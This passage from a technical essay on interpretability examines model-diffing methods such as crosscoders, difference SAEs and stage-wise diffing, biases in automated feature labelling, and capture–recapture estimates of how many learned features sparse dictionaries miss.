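‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (sum over unshared latents of zᵢ × (dᵢ,tuned − dᵢ,base))‖²

Only latents outside a reserved shared group can reduce this term. A change that adds almost nothing to the ordinary reconstruction error can be a large part of the difference between the two models, so training favors giving it a latent. Kassem and colleagues also had both models reply to ordinary prompts and trained on those replies, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the training text.

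For each model, they examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering and the most strongly activating examples linked one of these latents to the model's peculiarity. The new method succeeded on all ten models, the design with designated shared latents on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The paper calls the failures "false positives", but in medical terms they are false negatives. Ten models are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but BatchTopK's misses suggest that a method can produce few artefacts and still overlook about half of such changes.

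To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No latent appeared specific to either copy, and the relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is the easiest test of specificity, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. The models could not differ in how strongly or in what contexts they used a feature, so neither difference could make a shared feature look specific to one model. A harder test would use two models that differ only in how strongly they use the same features.

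Some of the successes were probably not new features. Steering the original model with the baking latent made it endorse the false claim, and steering it with a latent from a model trained on bad advice made it give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues take the second result to mean that the capability was present but normally inactive. At the least, the later layers of the original model could already respond to these directions. Their method gives good evidence of what fine-tuning changed, which includes more than the features it created.

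### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports one of the few experiments that compare how different stages of post-training affect features. The researchers trained two versions of each of two base models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

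They compared each post-trained version with the base model using a separate crosscoder, then trained one crosscoder on all three models. The joint crosscoder can show whether a feature absent from the base model is common to both post-trained versions or belongs to just one. The separate crosscoders can't show this because their dictionaries are unrelated.

Most latents had directions of similar length in all of the models. Supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that were highly specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On its face, this suggests that most features are reused and that the exceptions come largely from supervised fine-tuning.

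However, these crosscoders use the L1 penalty on the summed lengths of the directions, the same loss that produced the artefacts in Gemma. The paper doesn't report latent scaling or a comparison with BatchTopK, so some of the latents that look specific to supervised fine-tuning could be old features that became stronger or changed context.

This could affect the comparison between the two kinds of training as well as the totals. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high and trained on complete solutions in another model's style, so it may simply have changed the strengths of old features more. Shrinkage would make some of those changes look like new features. There is fairly good evidence that supervised fine-tuning changes the model more, but weaker evidence that it creates more features.

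The joint loss favours shared latents, so finding that most latents are shared is also less informative than it seems. This bias makes the estimated proportion of reuse too high, while shrinkage and decoupling make it too low. Nobody has measured either effect in these models.

The researchers also found separate evidence of reuse. On questions that only the trained version had answered correctly, they identified 50 latents in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active after reinforcement learning. Amplifying these latents in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model and the task. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the relevant machinery but did not activate it.

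This is plausible, but the test questions were ones that the base model got wrong, so any disturbance to its answers could only help. A random answer to a four-option question would be right a quarter of the time. The larger improvements are well above that level and the smallest is below it. Amplifying randomly chosen latents would show how much of the improvement comes from the disturbance alone.

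### Training on differences and in stages

A simpler way to avoid the preference for shared latents is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, x_chat − x_base. A feature with the same strength in both models cancels out, so it doesn't take up a latent. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 post from the group that developed latent scaling, reports that a difference SAE found many more chat-specific latents than a crosscoder did. Its latents also lacked the odd activation frequencies the group had seen in crosscoders. One would expect some distortion of frequencies in a crosscoder if new features have to be more frequent than reused ones to get a latent.

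A difference SAE should therefore have fewer false negatives, but it detects changes of any kind. If the apology direction has strength 4 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model, the difference contains that direction with strength 2.5, and the SAE may well learn a latent for it even though the feature is not new. Counting every latent in such a dictionary as a new feature would produce many false positives.

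The same post also describes training an SAE on the chat model alone and then applying latent scaling to its latents. This also found more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, whereas applying latent scaling to a base model's dictionary gave supposedly chat-specific latents that were not interpretable. An SAE trained on the chat model treats old directions in new contexts differently from a crosscoder. Suppose both models use the apology direction in letters, but the chat model also uses it after dangerous requests, equally often and with the same strength. The SAE can represent both uses with one latent, and latent scaling then gives a ratio of 0.5, because the direction is present in the base model on half of the latent's tokens. With a strict cut-off, this latent counts as reused, whereas a crosscoder would have a separate latent for dangerous requests and label it chat-only. Latents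 that both methods classify as new are therefore better candidates for new directions than those that only the crosscoder classifies as new.

A dictionary trained on a chat model's conversations differs from one trained on a base model's web text partly because the text differs, which is another source of false positives. Bricken and colleagues introduced stage-wise diffing in 2024 to address this. Researchers start with a dictionary for the base model and continue its training in two steps, changing the text in one and the model in the other, and then repeat the process with the steps reversed. Latents whose directions move when the model changes, but not when only the text changes, probably reflect fine-tuning. Starting from the same dictionary also avoids most of the random variation between separate training runs.

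The disadvantage of stage-wise diffing is that every latent starts as one trained on the base model. A new feature can get a latent only if further training redirects an old one to it, and a researcher may then mistake the new feature for an old one that has shifted. If no latent moves far enough, the new feature goes undetected. Stage-wise diffing should therefore produce fewer false positives than comparing two separate dictionaries, but it may miss more features that resemble nothing in the base model.

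## Whether new features are harder to interpret

Model diffing identifies latents that are probably specific to a post-trained model, so researchers can check whether these latents are hard to label. The streetlight caveat, which Marks and colleagues raise only as a possibility, depends on the premise that they are. The limited evidence mostly suggests that they are not, at least for new features that already have a latent.

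### How labelling could favour reused features

A labelling model can describe a latent only from the examples it receives, and these often come from web text. If a feature is active only in conversation, on one in every 10,000 conversation tokens, it would appear about 10 times in 10 million tokens of text that is 1% conversation. That is too few to fill the 40 snippets in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

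A misleading label may be worse than no label. Suppose a feature is strongly active when an assistant declines a request and weakly active in polite business letters. Researchers who looked for examples in web text would find only the letters and label the feature something like "formal apologies". They would then probably count it as reused rather than new.

The choice of text affects scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the labelling pipeline at a time in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The choice of text accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus-8B Instruct, an open model, and dictionary design accounted for 11%. Their four text collections covered web pages, Wikipedia and code, but none consisted of conversations with an assistant.

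New features could also be harder to interpret if they are hard to put into words. Pretraining text is mostly about things people have words for, but reinforcement learning could in principle create a feature without a name, such as one that is active on requests where longer answers earned higher rewards. Those requests might include tax questions, poems and travel plans. Jiralerspong and Bricken told their labelling model to keep explanations short and not to list alternatives, so it would probably name only the most common topic. They acknowledge that latents with low scores may represent real patterns that are hard to describe. But labelling models are usually assistants themselves, and can write "refuses a harmful request" as easily as "mentions a bridge".

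Detection scores also favour narrow triggers. A scorer can easily spot the word "meningitis", but recognising that a user has said something false requires knowledge of the facts. This doesn't necessarily lower the scores of new features as a group, because some of them detect the markers between turns of a dialogue, which are very narrow triggers. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external software tools. The most distinctive latents of the trained version detected the fixed template of a tool call rather than the general idea of using a tool.

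### How chat-specific latents score

The best evidence against the premise that new features are harder to interpret comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder include ones for jokes, false statements by the user, requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and the length of reply the user wants.

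Some latents make fine distinctions. One reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Another, for unethical content based on stereotypes, reached 48 when a user expressed dislike of French people but stayed at zero when a user asked how to build a bomb. A separate latent covers requests for harmful instructions.

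These examples are hand-picked, but Minder and colleagues also scored latents in bulk. They used latent scaling to rank the latents in the same two sets of 3,176 from most to least specific to the chat model. If latents specific to the chat model were harder to label, the most specific ones should have had the lowest detection scores. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, detection scores were about the same across the whole ranking.

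The low scores among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents came largely from features that the base model also had. The low-scoring latents were those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling, and these latents are the least specific to the chat model. L1 latents that were mostly free of these artefacts scored about as well as the BatchTopK ones. Someone with only the L1 crosscoder would have found relatively few of its chat-only latents interpretable, and might well have concluded that new features are hard to interpret.

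This counts against the premise, but less than it might seem to. The comparison leaves out ordinary shared latents, so chat-specific latents as a group could still score below reused ones. Many of these easily labelled latents may also be old directions in new contexts. If only a tenth of them were new directions, and those scored 0.65 while the rest scored 0.85, the average would be 0.83, which few people would distinguish from 0.85.

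### Features without a latent

Only latents receive detection scores, so equal scores for reused and new features don't rule out a large bias. Suppose a model has 100 reused and 100 new features, and 80 of the reused features but only 40 of the new ones get a latent. If 90% of the latents in each group then get a usable label, researchers will have labelled 72 reused features and 36 new ones, even though the new features that get a latent are no harder to label.

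The features that get a latent are probably also easier to label than the rest, because they tend to be frequent and strong and so provide more and clearer examples.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much their latents leave out. Over full replies, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. The chat model's reconstruction error, used without the latents, closed slightly more. So the error, which nobody can label, contains at least as much of what makes the chat model different as the latents do. The latents did much better on the first nine tokens of a reply, where they closed 78% of the gap and the error closed far less.

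The error includes old features that the crosscoder reconstructs imprecisely, so it isn't necessarily made up of new ones. But it could clearly also contain many new features that have never been scored for interpretability.

### Filters built into studies

Researchers also discard latents on purpose. Jiralerspong and Bricken give an unusually full account of how many latents they left out of their paper, among those their dictionary reserved for one model or the other.

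| Latents remaining | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Not dead and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented in the main text | 4 | 1 |

Each step makes sense for a safety audit. But a language model flagged features based on their labels, using a prompt that listed concerns such as bias, deception and violence, so it would have missed an important feature with an unremarkable label. The last five features were those with the clearest interpretations and steering effects.

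Among the reserved latents that were not dead, 87% of Qwen's and 80% of Llama's were interpretable. These rates are high, but the breakdown doesn't cover shared latents, so the two groups can't be compared. Dead latents made up 15% of the reserved latents and 5.0% of the whole dictionary, which implies about 4% of the shared ones. The higher share among reserved latents might mean that exclusive features are harder to learn, or that the two models had fewer of them than the 13,106 latents reserved. Both models are chat models, so a feature exclusive to one of them did not necessarily arise after pretraining.

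Jiralerspong and Bricken used a stricter filter when they compared how exclusive the latents of two crosscoders were. They sampled 500 latents of each kind and kept only those that were active, had a detection score of at least 0.8 and had a clear effect when used for steering. To check the effect, they steered the model while it answered three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and a judge had to rate the clarity of the change at least 3 out of 5. A latent that matters only when the model is writing code could easily fail this test, and they note that the filter may wrongly remove latents with subtle or complex effects.

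The filter suited their purpose of comparing two crosscoders on good-quality latents. But because of the filter, the results can't show how many exclusive latents fail these tests, or whether exclusive latents fail more often than shared ones.

A filter can also favour frequent features directly. Shportko and colleagues looked for latents with an activation rate of at least 30% on tool-use text and at most 10% on general text. In the crosscoder for their main steering test, seven of about 819 reserved latents met this criterion. Steering with one of them raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. But a new feature that is active in only one of every hundred tool calls could not have reached the 30% threshold.

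Pass/fail results for individual latents are also noisy. The detection score that Jiralerspong and Bricken used is the share of 20 snippets that the scorer classifies correctly, so a latent needs 16 correct to pass. If the classifications are independent, a latent with a long-run score of 75% will pass 41% of the time, and one with a long-run score of 85% will fail 17% of the time.

A latent's detection score also depends on which examples are drawn. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples for the same latents, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 7 to 18% of the variance in scores. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Averages were far steadier. For the small model Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four text collections. Comparing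 the averages of large groups, as Minder and colleagues did, is therefore much safer than sorting latents one at a time.

### Good labels for random models

Labelling can also lead to the opposite error, where latents are approved even though they match nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For the random copies, only the SAE had learned anything, which reverses the experiments with frozen dictionaries, where the model was trained but the dictionary mostly wasn't.

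The random copies can't predict text, yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, their latents scored similarly to those from the trained models. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, a score in which the scorer judges whether a snippet has the right tokens marked. van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable, but detection scores were also similar for the random and trained models.

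As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. Scores fell to about chance. A good score therefore requires some regular relation between the text and the activations. A random network also has such a relation, because the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers.

The latents did differ in how many distinct tokens they were active on. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

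H = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

where sₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random copies it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models, only that a high average score is not enough to show that they have found learned features.

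If the same thing happens in trained models, it probably inflates the reuse share. A latent that only tracks a word would appear in both the base and post-trained models, since both process the same words, and researchers would count it as reused. Suppose a dictionary has latents for 800 reused features and 100 new ones, plus 300 latents that track single words and match no feature. The observed reuse share would be 92% instead of 89%.

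### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with features whose origin is known, such as those researchers planted by fine-tuning. It would then record whether each feature gets a latent and whether that latent gets a usable label. A test that started with latents would miss the failures where a feature has no latent.

A comparison would need to match each new feature with a reused one of similar frequency and strength, because rare latents may be harder to label regardless of origin. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that latents which recur across training runs are more frequent and better scored than those which don't. Suppose 90% of common latents and 60% of rare ones get a usable label, whether they are new or reused. If 80% of reused latents but only 30% of new ones are common, 84% of reused latents and 69% of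 new ones will get a usable label. New latents will seem harder to label because they are new, even though the difference is entirely due to frequency.

Matching new and reused features on properties such as frequency shows whether newness itself makes features harder to label. Correcting an observed reuse share also requires the unmatched rates, because the count still leaves out features that were missed because they are rare.

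The prompts for the labelling and scoring models should not reveal which features are new. A snippet in chat format gives a strong hint, so the examples for both groups of features should come from conversations, as should the snippets where the latent is inactive. Otherwise a label as vague as "replies from an assistant" could score well by separating conversations from web pages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that labels score better when the test includes the strongest activations, so the snippets should also include weak ones. Using several draws of examples would reduce the noise, and latents from a randomised copy of the model would show what score a label can get without any learned feature.

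The test wouldn't have to be large. Treating the groups as independent, about 25 features in each would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 85% to 50%, which would make a true reuse share of 90% look like 94%. Having the same chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 75% would take about 250 features in each group, but a drop of that size would hardly matter, since it would make a true share of 90% look like 91%.

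## Estimating how much has been missed

Researchers can't check whether a feature without a latent is easy to label, but they may be able to estimate how many such features there are. Ecologists estimate how many animals they never trap, and epidemiologists how many patients never reach a register, by comparing several incomplete lists. If the lists overlap heavily, probably few cases are missing from all of them. Unlike ecologists, interpretability researchers can also measure how much of a model's behaviour the latents leave unexplained.

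### Capture–recapture

Suppose an ecologist catches 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 150 fish, and 30 of them have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. For catches of n₁ and n₂ animals with m in common, the estimate is

N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. She has seen 320 different fish, so by this estimate she has missed 680. Chapman's variant, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, reduces the bias in small samples and gives a total of 978 fish here. *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies it to two sets of case reports.

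In epidemiology, lists of patients replace the catches. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* describes how the method spread from ecology to checking cancer registries. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* estimated that routine phone surveillance in the Marches region of Italy had found only 14% of cases of sudden paralysis in children.

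The estimate depends on several assumptions:

1. The population is closed, which Fewster (2015) defines as no births, deaths, immigration or emigration during the study.
2. Every case on a list is real.
3. Researchers can tell when two lists contain the same case.
4. Being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other.
5. Every case has the same chance of being on a given list.

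Real lists often violate the last two assumptions. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe or chronic cases. If those cases are also more likely to reach the other list, the lists overlap too much, the estimated total is too low and surveillance looks more complete than it is. Testing for this dependence takes at least three lists, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*. Even then, every method has to assume some form of independence between lists, according to *drpop* (2021).

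With more than two catches, the animals that turn up only once or twice are the most informative, because they most resemble those that never turn up. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, used them to handle populations in which some animals are harder to catch. If S different animals turned up, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the usual form of Chao's estimate is

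N ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Someone who has recorded 500 species of butterfly, 100 of them once and 50 twice, should therefore expect at least 100 more.

The formula gives a lower bound on the number of animals missed. If an animal's captures follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, its chances of being caught zero, one or two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and ½λ²e^(−λ). Adding these up over all animals and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂ for the expected counts, where f₀ is the number never caught. This holds however λ varies between animals. Animals with λ close to zero add to f₀ but hardly at all to f₁ or f₂, so the true number missed can be far above the bound.

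### Repeated training as repeated trapping

Training several dictionaries on the same activations, with different random starting values, is a little like the repeated trapping used in capture–recapture. No published study appears to have applied that method to sparse dictionaries, but several have measured the overlap between dictionaries that it requires.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) first reported how small that overlap can be, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M and paired the latents to maximize their similarity. A pair counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

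Some of these orphans had good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, and the other dictionary contained nothing like it. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their high scores, but the examples still suggest that a single run misses some features a person could easily understand.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but individual latents tended to reappear either almost always or almost never.

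| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other runs they reappear in | 95% or more | 5% or less |
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens they are active on | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The last two rows cover only labels with detection scores above 0.7. A typical unstable latent is active on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one is active on phrases like "no longer". Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy using only their labels, without being told what the groups were.

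Stable latents also have a larger effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, using four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

Whether a latent reappears seems to depend on something the model learned. When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although detection scores could still be high.

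### Unequal chances of being found

Treating two of these runs as two catches gives n₁ = n₂ = 16,384 and m = 0.75 × 16,384 = 12,288. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then 16,384/0.75, or about 21,800 features. This implies that a single run found three quarters of all the features, which is too optimistic.

The estimate requires every feature to be equally easy to find, and the table above shows that they are not. Let pᵢ be the chance that a run finds feature i, and suppose the runs are independent. Each run then finds N × (mean of p) features on average, and two runs have N × (mean of p²) in common. Putting these into the formula gives

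N̂ ≈ N × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

The mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p, so the fraction cannot exceed 1. The estimate is right if all the chances are equal and too low otherwise.

The error can be large. Suppose the hypothetical disease with 10,000 infections had a second, independent list with the same chances of recording severe and mild cases as the hospital records. Each list would have 1,250 names, and about 663 would appear on both, including 640 severe cases. The estimate would be about 2,360 infections, less than a quarter of the true number.

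For the GPT-2 dictionaries, the overlap between two runs is compatible with almost any total number of features. In the illustrative table below, every run finds all of the easy features and a fixed proportion of the hard ones. In every row, each run finds 16,384 features, and two runs share 12,288.

| Chance of finding a hard feature | Easy features | Hard features | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
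| 75% | 0 | 21,800 | 21,800 |
| 25% | 10,900 | 21,800 | 32,800 |
| 5% | 12,100 | 86,200 | 98,300 |
| 1% | 12,200 | 413,700 | 426,000 |

With 96 runs, researchers can estimate each latent's chance of reappearing in another run. A latent with chance p stands for 1/p features, so one with a 50% chance stands for two, the one this run found and a similar one it missed. The more stable 90% of the dictionary could stand for fewer than 20,000 features. The uncertainty comes from the unstable tenth, about 1,640 latents. They stand for 33,000 features if each has a 5% chance of reappearing, 164,000 if each has a 1% chance, and 1.6 million if each has a 0.1% chance. With 95 comparisons, researchers can barely distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

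Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that this is a general problem. When many cases have almost no chance of appearing on any list, the expected squared error of such an estimate can be infinite. Populations can match in the cases observed and still differ enormously in the cases missed. The paper suggests estimating only the number of cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds a chosen threshold.

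Pooling independent dictionary runs would let researchers count features fairly well even when each run has only a small chance of finding them. A feature with a 5% chance of being found in each run, for example, has a 99% chance of turning up at least once in 96 runs. But the count would leave out the features with the lowest detection probabilities, which are the ones the streetlight argument is about.

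Epidemiologists can also group cases with similar chances of being detected, for example by severity, and make a separate estimate for each group. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found traits that could define such groups for latents. Using six statistics from a single run on Pythia-70M, they could rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, crowded latents were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Grouping latents by these statistics should reduce the bias, but the chances of detection would still vary within each group.

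### The researcher chooses the size of the catch

The naive estimate grows with the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose (16,384 latents here), whereas an ecologist's catch depends partly on how many fish there are. In another set of runs on the same layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 45% of latents were stable with 16,384 latents, 44% with twice as many and 43% with four times as many. If average reappearance also stayed at about 75%, quadrupling the dictionary would raise the estimate from 21,800 to 87,400 without any change in the model. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries, which would make the estimate rise even faster.

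Other settings matter at least as much. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs when 64 latents could be active at a time, but only 3% did when 256 could. Ghosh and Mathai found that matches also become much more common with more training data. With an older design that uses a sparsity penalty, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. An estimate based on that design would suggest that dictionaries miss very little, although the older design explained less of the variance than the TopK dictionary (83% against 89%).

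Two runs can also capture the same thing with latents that don't match. Suppose a model uses a whole plane to represent something. One run might cover the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, and another with three latents halfway between those. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane, but the closest latents from the two runs are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so none match under the 0.7 rule. A researcher would count six different features and no recaptures, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be infinite.

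Something like this probably happens in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though their directions differ. They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but the confined ones reappeared in only about a quarter of them. They add that this may not explain every unstable latent.

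Failed matches also undermine Chao's bound. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, about 103,000 latents (35%) appeared only once. The other 192,000 can include at most 96,000 features that appeared exactly twice, so the formula would estimate that all nine runs missed at least 55,000 features. If most of the latents that appeared once are different ways of dividing up the same subspaces, this lower bound could be far above the true number.

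Matching can also mistake two different latents for the same one. Ecologists sometimes make this error when they identify animals from DNA in hair or droppings, and it makes the population look too small. It seems to be the lesser problem for latents. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best candidates.

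Comparing features by their effects instead of their directions doesn't give a single answer either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies image models, tests whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to other runs. Of 640 sampled features, 50 had effects that carried over to all four other runs in one setting, 211 in another and 368 in a third.

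### Features that every run misses

Unequal capture probabilities leave some trace in the data if they are above zero. A feature that no run can find has a capture probability of exactly zero, which statisticians call a structural zero. It adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, or to the number of latents seen once or twice, so further runs of the same kind will never reveal it.

A dictionary that is too small can produce structural zeros by itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Suppose every run found exactly the 4,096 most frequent features. Any two runs would overlap completely, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would be 4,096. A researcher relying on that estimate would conclude that the runs had found every feature, although they had missed three quarters of them.

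A milder version of this has theoretical support. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They prove that, under some conditions on the text and the sparsity, a dictionary close to the best possible for its size recovers the most common of those directions, and that larger dictionaries of this kind recover more of them. In two large embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Runs that agree on the common features have fewer latents left for the rare ones, so they may also miss the same rare ones.

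Korznikov and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulation. The TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent, but only 43% at realistic frequencies, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. The other three designs also missed the rare features, so comparing designs would not necessarily reveal them.

High agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a dictionary is complete. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should prioritize agreement, and they report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK dictionaries. In their simulation, agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true features. But the simulation had 16 features and 16 latents per dictionary, so every feature could have its own latent. Their recovery measure also averages over matched pairs, and the number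 of pairs is the size of the smaller set. A dictionary whose 4,096 latents perfectly matched 4,096 of 16,384 features would get a perfect score.

However many dictionaries are trained on text without conversation, none can find features that are active only in conversation. Capture–recapture estimates would therefore be most misleading about the features most likely to have come from post-training.

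### Which lists could be independent

In each of the three studies of reappearance (Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues), the runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The runs therefore don't provide independent lists of latents. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably makes latents easier to match.

One alternative is to compare dictionaries trained on different text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different collections and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Capture-recapture estimates from these overlaps range from 28,000 to 63,000 features, but they have two opposing biases, and nobody knows which is larger. Features that are common in both collections are more likely to appear in both dictionaries, which makes the estimate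 too low, while features that are active in only one collection cannot be recaptured in the other, which makes it too high.

A list that doesn't come from a dictionary would be better. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets for properties that a good dictionary ought to represent, such as sentiment and the language of a text, and tested how well the best single latent could predict each one. If a dictionary had good latents for 45 of the 61, that would suggest a detection probability of 74% for features of this kind. They acknowledge that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. People list properties that have names, and a labelling model also does best with these, so the two lists are probably positively dependent.

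Researchers can also start from a behaviour, find a direction for it without training a dictionary, as they did for refusal, and then look for a matching latent. A long list of such directions, for things that assistants do and base models mostly don't, would come closer to an independent sample of features from post-training. It would still leave out behaviour that nobody had thought to examine.

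Any of these schemes could first be tried on artificial data, since a method that failed there would be hard to trust on a real model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a standard set of 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in hierarchies so that a specific feature is active only when a more general one is. Researchers could train several dictionaries on it, estimate the number of features from the overlap between them, and compare the estimate with the true number.

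### What remains in the reconstruction error

A feature that every dictionary misses can still affect what a model writes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* measures the combined effect of everything a crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which doesn't require knowing how many features that includes.

To do this, Minder and colleagues combined the crosscoder's reconstructions and errors from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in different ways. The table shows how much of the KL divergence gap each combination closed, averaged over 512 conversations.

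| Reconstruction from | Error from | Full responses | First nine tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0% | 0% |
| Chat model | Base model | 59% | 78% |
| Base model | Chat model | Slightly over 59% | Much less than 78% |

The nine tokens are the second through tenth of each response, where the two models differ most. The percentages for full responses add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a total.

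For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two activations. Moving halfway from the base model's activation to the chat model's would therefore close 75% of the KL gap, and two components that each covered half the distance would each close 75% on their own. Closing 59% of the gap would take only about 36% of the distance. The rule may be inaccurate for differences this large, but it shows why closing 59% of the gap does not mean capturing 59% of the features, or even 59% of the change.

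The experiment does limit how complete the crosscoder can be. With every latent in use, 41% of the gap remains, including the effects of structural zeros. Missed features can account for at most the error's share of the gap, which is 41% if we credit the latents first, or about 60% if we credit the error first. Part of the error comes from imprecise reconstruction, so missed features could account for much less, and a crosscoder that missed no new features could have produced the same result.

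The limit also applies only to average behaviour on ordinary requests. A feature that completely changes the model's response in one conversation in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 512. The gap excludes any change in how later layers respond to a feature, because all three combinations pass through the chat model's later layers.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by training ten crosscoders instead of one, pooling their latents and measuring the gap again. If the pooled latents closed far more than 59% of the gap, much of what any single run misses would be due to chance, and further runs would find more. If they closed only slightly more than 59%, the runs would all be missing the same things, and researchers would need different training text or a different method to find them.

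## Correcting the observed reuse share

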